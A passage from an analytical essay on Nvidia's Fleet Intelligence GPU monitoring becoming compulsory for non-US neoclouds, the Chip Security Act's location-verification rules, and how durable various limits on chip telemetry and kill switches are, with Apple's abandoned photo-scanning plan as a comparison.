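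The recent history of Nvidia's monitoring software gives all three claims some support. The argument is weaker when a limit is built into hardware or when several parties that distrust each other would have to agree to lift it.

### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to required

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that would let data-centre operators monitor all their GPUs from one dashboard. Installation would be optional, and customers would manage the data themselves. The software would send readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia but couldn't change anything on the GPUs. Nvidia added that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

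Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the dashboard could show where chips were, but that smugglers could choose not to install it. Nvidia also couldn't use the software to switch off a smuggled chip it discovered this way. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country chips were in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling.

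A small program called an agent runs on the customer's servers. According to Nvidia (2026), the things it monitors include each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors. It also monitors the server's processor, disk and network use, and its drivers and software containers. The agent only reads this information, and its code is open source, so customers can check what it collects. It can also write the readings to a local file.

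In May 2026, Nvidia made the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free. It has Nvidia's remote attestation service check the integrity of each GPU daily or on demand, and the customer sees a pass or fail. These checks work on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100's generation. The owner of an H100 can therefore send Nvidia telemetry without giving anyone evidence that the chip is intact.

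The May release already included one use of data beyond the customer's own dashboard. Nvidia said it would continuously gather anonymous fault data from all its users for future models that predict failures.

The pressure to enrol in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies there had to join to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. Other companies could still refuse, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

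On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia would also continue to visit customers' sites.

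### What changed and what did not

In less than a year, one group of customers lost the option to decline the tool, and the US government gained access to some of its results. Nothing in Nvidia's statement indicates that the agent collects any new data. In its December announcement, Nvidia had called the tool opt-in but hadn't promised to keep it that way, so it could change the policy without breaking a promise.

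Accounts differ on who verifies the chips. According to Nvidia's statement, customers do. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the tool lets Nvidia verify them during BIS inspections. A customer that hands over its own inventory report knows exactly what the government has received. If Nvidia supplies the information, the customer may not know what BIS has received, and BIS could ask Nvidia for the rest of the telemetry. TechRadar adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty.

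The software gives customers some control. They run and download the inventory reports themselves and can set how long the service keeps data, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Version 1.6 added firmware and driver versions to the inventory report and made all the data available to other programs through a public interface, according to release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. These changes make the data easier to pass on, but they don't show that the agent reads more than before.

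The episode supports the claim that once a channel exists, new uses for it take little extra work. Nvidia didn't have to design a chip or write new firmware to turn a maintenance tool into an export-control tool. But this applies only to data the agent already collects. Copying a customer's prompts or model weights would take new code, which outsiders could notice because the agent is open source. They couldn't inspect Nvidia's cloud service in the same way. The service could, for example, estimate a chip's location from the address and timing of its messages without any change to the agent.

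Neoclouds may also have to send more data than the audit needs. BIS wants to know which chips a neocloud has and where they are, so it has no obvious use for power and utilisation readings, which can reveal when an operator trains models. The agent's parts can run separately, according to its documentation. Nvidia could therefore offer neoclouds a version that sends only an inventory, locations and integrity results, but it didn't say in its statement whether they may turn off the rest.

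A neocloud that refused to install the tool would keep the chips it already had but might find it harder to buy more. Some companies are willing to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia. He worried that new export rules could slow business with honest customers, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its sales approved.

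Fleet Intelligence is only one case, and it isn't an audit of local enforcement because the GPUs have no rule to enforce. It is better evidence of how a company may reuse a channel than of how often this happens.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress was considering location checks before Nvidia announced its software. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The Act called for location tracking of GPUs but didn't specify the method. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

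The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that it would require the Commerce Department to put location verification in place and chip makers to share credible information about possible diversion. The department would also study further safeguards against the misuse, theft or unauthorised transfer of chips. The original bill's duty to report had covered tampering as well as diversion.

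Infobae reports that the Act would also allow site inspections or sworn statements from companies instead of an electronic check. A sworn statement discloses only what the company chooses to write, but it is weak evidence if the company is willing to lie. An inspection gives better evidence but lets the inspector see the building. If the Commerce Department accepted either one, a company could comply without its chips sending any messages.

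Cost may still lead companies to choose the electronic option. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae, a signal from the chip is the hardest method to evade, and CSET found in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest. A cloud company that already has to run Fleet Intelligence would have little reason to pay for inspections as well.

By November, the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final version. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott's was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for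 half a century.

The Act has also carried wording against kill switches and geofencing (limiting a chip to certain places), but it isn't clear whether this survived. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little, and she describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring without mentioning kill switches. Infobae says the Act would only help to locate chips and wouldn't let anyone disable them. The exact wording matters because an Act that merely doesn't require a kill switch might leave the Commerce Department free to propose one after its study. Operators would have more protection if the Act forbade the department to require one.

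### How demand for the data grows

In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling, which it denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the Chip Security Act and predicted strong political pressure on companies to verify where their chips are. Demand for Fleet Intelligence's location data grew in those few weeks, although the software had not become more accurate.

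Demand doesn't always lead to new rules, however. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful lobbying campaign against a different bill, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. More demand for location data also doesn't mean more demand for information about what the chips compute.

The next demand may be for information about customers. According to Eastland, Commerce Department rules issued in November 2026 took a first step towards preventing Chinese companies from using large clusters of chips over the internet. A location check can't enforce such a restriction because it doesn't show who has logged in to a chip. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies to keep at least 51% of their computing services with customers outside China. To prove compliance, a company would need records of how much computing each customer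 had bought. Fleet Intelligence already measures utilisation, so someone with the company's customer list might be able to match that utilisation to customers.

The duty to report diversion could also let the government learn more from the same software and data. Without that duty, a chip maker can treat an unexpected location as a matter between itself and its customer. Under the Act, it might have to tell the Commerce Department. If the final text covers tampering, it might have to report a failed integrity check too.

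Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The system for locating chips could then also stop them.

Critics could call this function creep, but Foster described a similar plan in 2025, so nobody who votes for the location bill can claim that he hid his intentions. The licensing bill would also need its own majority. Even so, a ban on kill switches in the Chip Security Act wouldn't stop a later Congress from requiring them.

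### Objections from Nvidia, China and the chip industry

China treated possible American tracking of chips as a security threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

Nvidia's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in early August, argues that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers because anyone who gained control of it could shut down important systems. It notes that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use Nvidia GPUs, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

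This is a good argument against a single hidden command that can stop every chip. It applies less well to a rule that covers only data-centre AI chips and announces its checks, and it hardly applies to attestation, which Nvidia sells as a security feature. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia also rejected a comparison with phone-finding apps, because such features are optional and the user controls them. A neocloud that has to run Fleet Intelligence knows about the monitoring but can't freely refuse it, so the new requirement only partly meets the standard Nvidia set in 2025.

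China's suspicion is also reasonable, even though its government has an interest in promoting Chinese chips. A foreign customer can't run its own firmware on a chip that accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so it has to trust both Nvidia and any government that could give Nvidia orders. Using Fleet Intelligence for American audits gives such customers another reason for concern, although the tool can't disable anything.

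The chip industry objected mainly on practical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. The November announcement makes it hard to argue that no such tool can exist, but the industry could still reasonably object that nobody has shown how well the tool works against a customer who is trying to deceive it.

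Nvidia also questioned whether smuggling justified the response, telling MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the amount of diverted technology was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. If the amount were as small as Nvidia said, it would be harder to justify collecting location data from every neocloud outside the United States. But US prosecutors have accused people linked to Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

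### When the chip maker already has the data

Supporters of location checks answer privacy objections by saying that chip makers already collect much more than location. Fleet Intelligence supports this, because an operator that already sends Nvidia its power use, utilisation and errors reveals little more by adding which country its chips are in.

This is a fair answer for an operator that chose to send Nvidia everything, since the main change for it is that the Commerce Department can now see some of the results. Nvidia also offers a toolkit called DCGM, which runs locally and leaves operators to build their own dashboards, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator that relied on DCGM and sent nothing to Nvidia has more to lose, because it might now have to send the full set of readings.

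Who receives the data also matters. Nvidia can use telemetry to improve its products or decide whom to supply, but a government can use it to prosecute someone, so a company having information doesn't show that a state should have it too.

The reply is therefore better as a criticism of current practice than as a defence of the audit. If chip makers hold detailed telemetry from thousands of customers, a future law could demand it. Rejecting the location check would leave that data in place. Limiting the mandatory tool to identity, location and integrity, and prohibiting chip makers from making other telemetry a condition of sale, would do more for privacy.

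### Apple's plan to check photos on phones

In August 2021, Apple announced a system with a cryptographic limit on disclosure. When a user uploaded photos to iCloud, the phone would compare each photo's fingerprint with those of known child sexual abuse images and attach an encrypted record of the result to the photo. Apple could read the records of matching photos only if an account had about 30 matches. A person at Apple would then look at low-resolution copies of those photos and, if the matches were correct, report the account to a child-protection organisation.

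The threshold relied on secret sharing, a way to divide a key so that nobody can recover it from too few pieces. With a threshold of 30, the phone could hide the key as the first coefficient, *a*₀, of a secret formula:

*y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₂₉*x*²⁹.

Each matching photo would give Apple one point on this curve. With 30 points, Apple could solve for all 30 coefficients and get the key. With 29, it would learn nothing about the key, because for every possible value of *a*₀, some curve would still pass through those points. A policy change at Apple couldn't unlock the records of an account that had only 29 matches.

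Critics mostly objected to parts of the system that had no such protection. A government could order Apple to add other images to the database, such as political posters. Apple replied that it would refuse, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. But the phone had no way to check what a fingerprint represented. Apple could also have changed the software to check photos that the user hadn't uploaded. Within weeks, researchers had used a version of the fingerprinting function that they had found on Apple devices to construct pairs of different images with the same fingerprint.

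Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a campaign group that wanted the plan revived, Apple said that scanning privately stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. It also warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to surveillance of other kinds. By then Apple had accepted much of its critics' argument, including their warning about function creep.

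An audit of AI chips could have the same weakness. A cryptographic proof might reveal only that an operator's total was below a limit, but a firmware update could change what the chip counts towards that total, and the proof would not prevent this.

The comparison is limited because Apple's plan would have examined the private photos of a vast number of people, whereas an attestation doesn't read an operator's data. The plan also met strong public resistance before launch. Neoclouds are unlikely to get as much sympathy, and Fleet Intelligence was already in use when Nvidia made it compulsory for them. Still, Apple's retreat shows that a company can choose not to build a channel when enough people object early.

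### Whether an update could do the same to a silent chip

Defenders of audits can point out that local enforcement is also vulnerable to function creep, because a firmware update could make a silent chip start reporting. An audit is therefore responsible only for the risk it adds. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the chance of an overseer making a chip report on its operator within ten years is 20% for a silent chip and 30% for an audited one. The audit would then be responsible for 10 percentage points of risk.

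The size of the difference depends on what the overseer would still need to build:

| What a reporting system needs | Silent chip with updatable firmware | Chip with daily identified attestation |
|---|---|---|
| A way to change the firmware | Already there | Already there |
| A connection out of the building | Missing at an offline site | There, if attestation uses the internet |
| A server and staff to receive reports | Missing | Already there |
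| A list that links chips to owners | There only if inspectors use one | Probably there |
| Records from before the change | None outside the operator's control | Already with the verifier |

The counter-argument is strongest for internet-connected silent chips with registered owners. An overseer could make these chips report if it had an update, a server and the legal power to use them. The counter-argument is weaker for chips at offline sites, where someone would have to carry the new reports out. It doesn't apply to circuits that no update can change, such as Petrie's embedded off-switches.

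The audit exposes more of the past, even if it makes future reporting no more likely. An update to a chip that sends no reports can only start collecting data from that day on, although it might also release any counts or receipts still stored on the chip. A verifier that has received daily attestations from 10,000 chips for three years already has about 11 million records. A new government could search them for events that took place before anyone knew its plans.

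On the other hand, attestation can make some kinds of function creep harder. If the chip maker publishes its firmware and the expected fingerprint, an owner can use attestation to check that a chip is running it. The maker then can't secretly send a few targeted chips a version that reports on their owners. Owners of a silent chip without attestation can't make this check. Attestation wouldn't protect owners from an openly announced update that they all had to install.

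### Which limits would take more than a promise to remove

Some limits on disclosure depend on what the hardware can do, and others on a decision that someone could reverse:

| Limit | What keeps it in place | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has deleted all copies of a detailed log | The data no longer exists | Nothing for that log, though a court could order the operator to keep later ones |
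| Chips can't use a permanent pseudonym | Fixed circuits | New chips |
| Chips change pseudonym every week | Firmware | An update |
| Five of seven governments must approve each new rule | Public keys in the chips | Agreement among five governments |
| The monitoring agent can only read | The agent's code | A new version |
| GPUs have no kill switch | The chip maker's firmware and policy | Possibly an update |
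| Customers may refuse monitoring | The chip maker's policy | An announcement |
| The law forbids kill switches | The statute | Another statute |

Nvidia's statement that its chips have no kill switch may be true, but it describes the chips as they are now. If Petrie is right that a firmware update could add a licence check to the H100, the H100 has no kill switch only because Nvidia has chosen not to write one and no law requires it to.

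A limit can last much longer if several parties must agree to lift it. Suppose one company can lift a limit by itself, and has a 20% chance of doing so each year. The chance that the limit lasts ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If three independent parties must all agree in the same year, and each has a 20% chance of wanting the change, the chance that all three agree is 0.2^3, or 0.8% a year. The limit then has about a 92% chance of lasting ten years.

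But real parties often respond to the same events. Within about three weeks of Huang's resignation, Nvidia made its tool compulsory for neoclouds abroad, and congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. Needing approval from a company, a regulator and a legislature in the same country may therefore add less protection than calculated. Also requiring approval from rival governments should help more, because a scandal in the US is unlikely to make the Chinese government want the same change.
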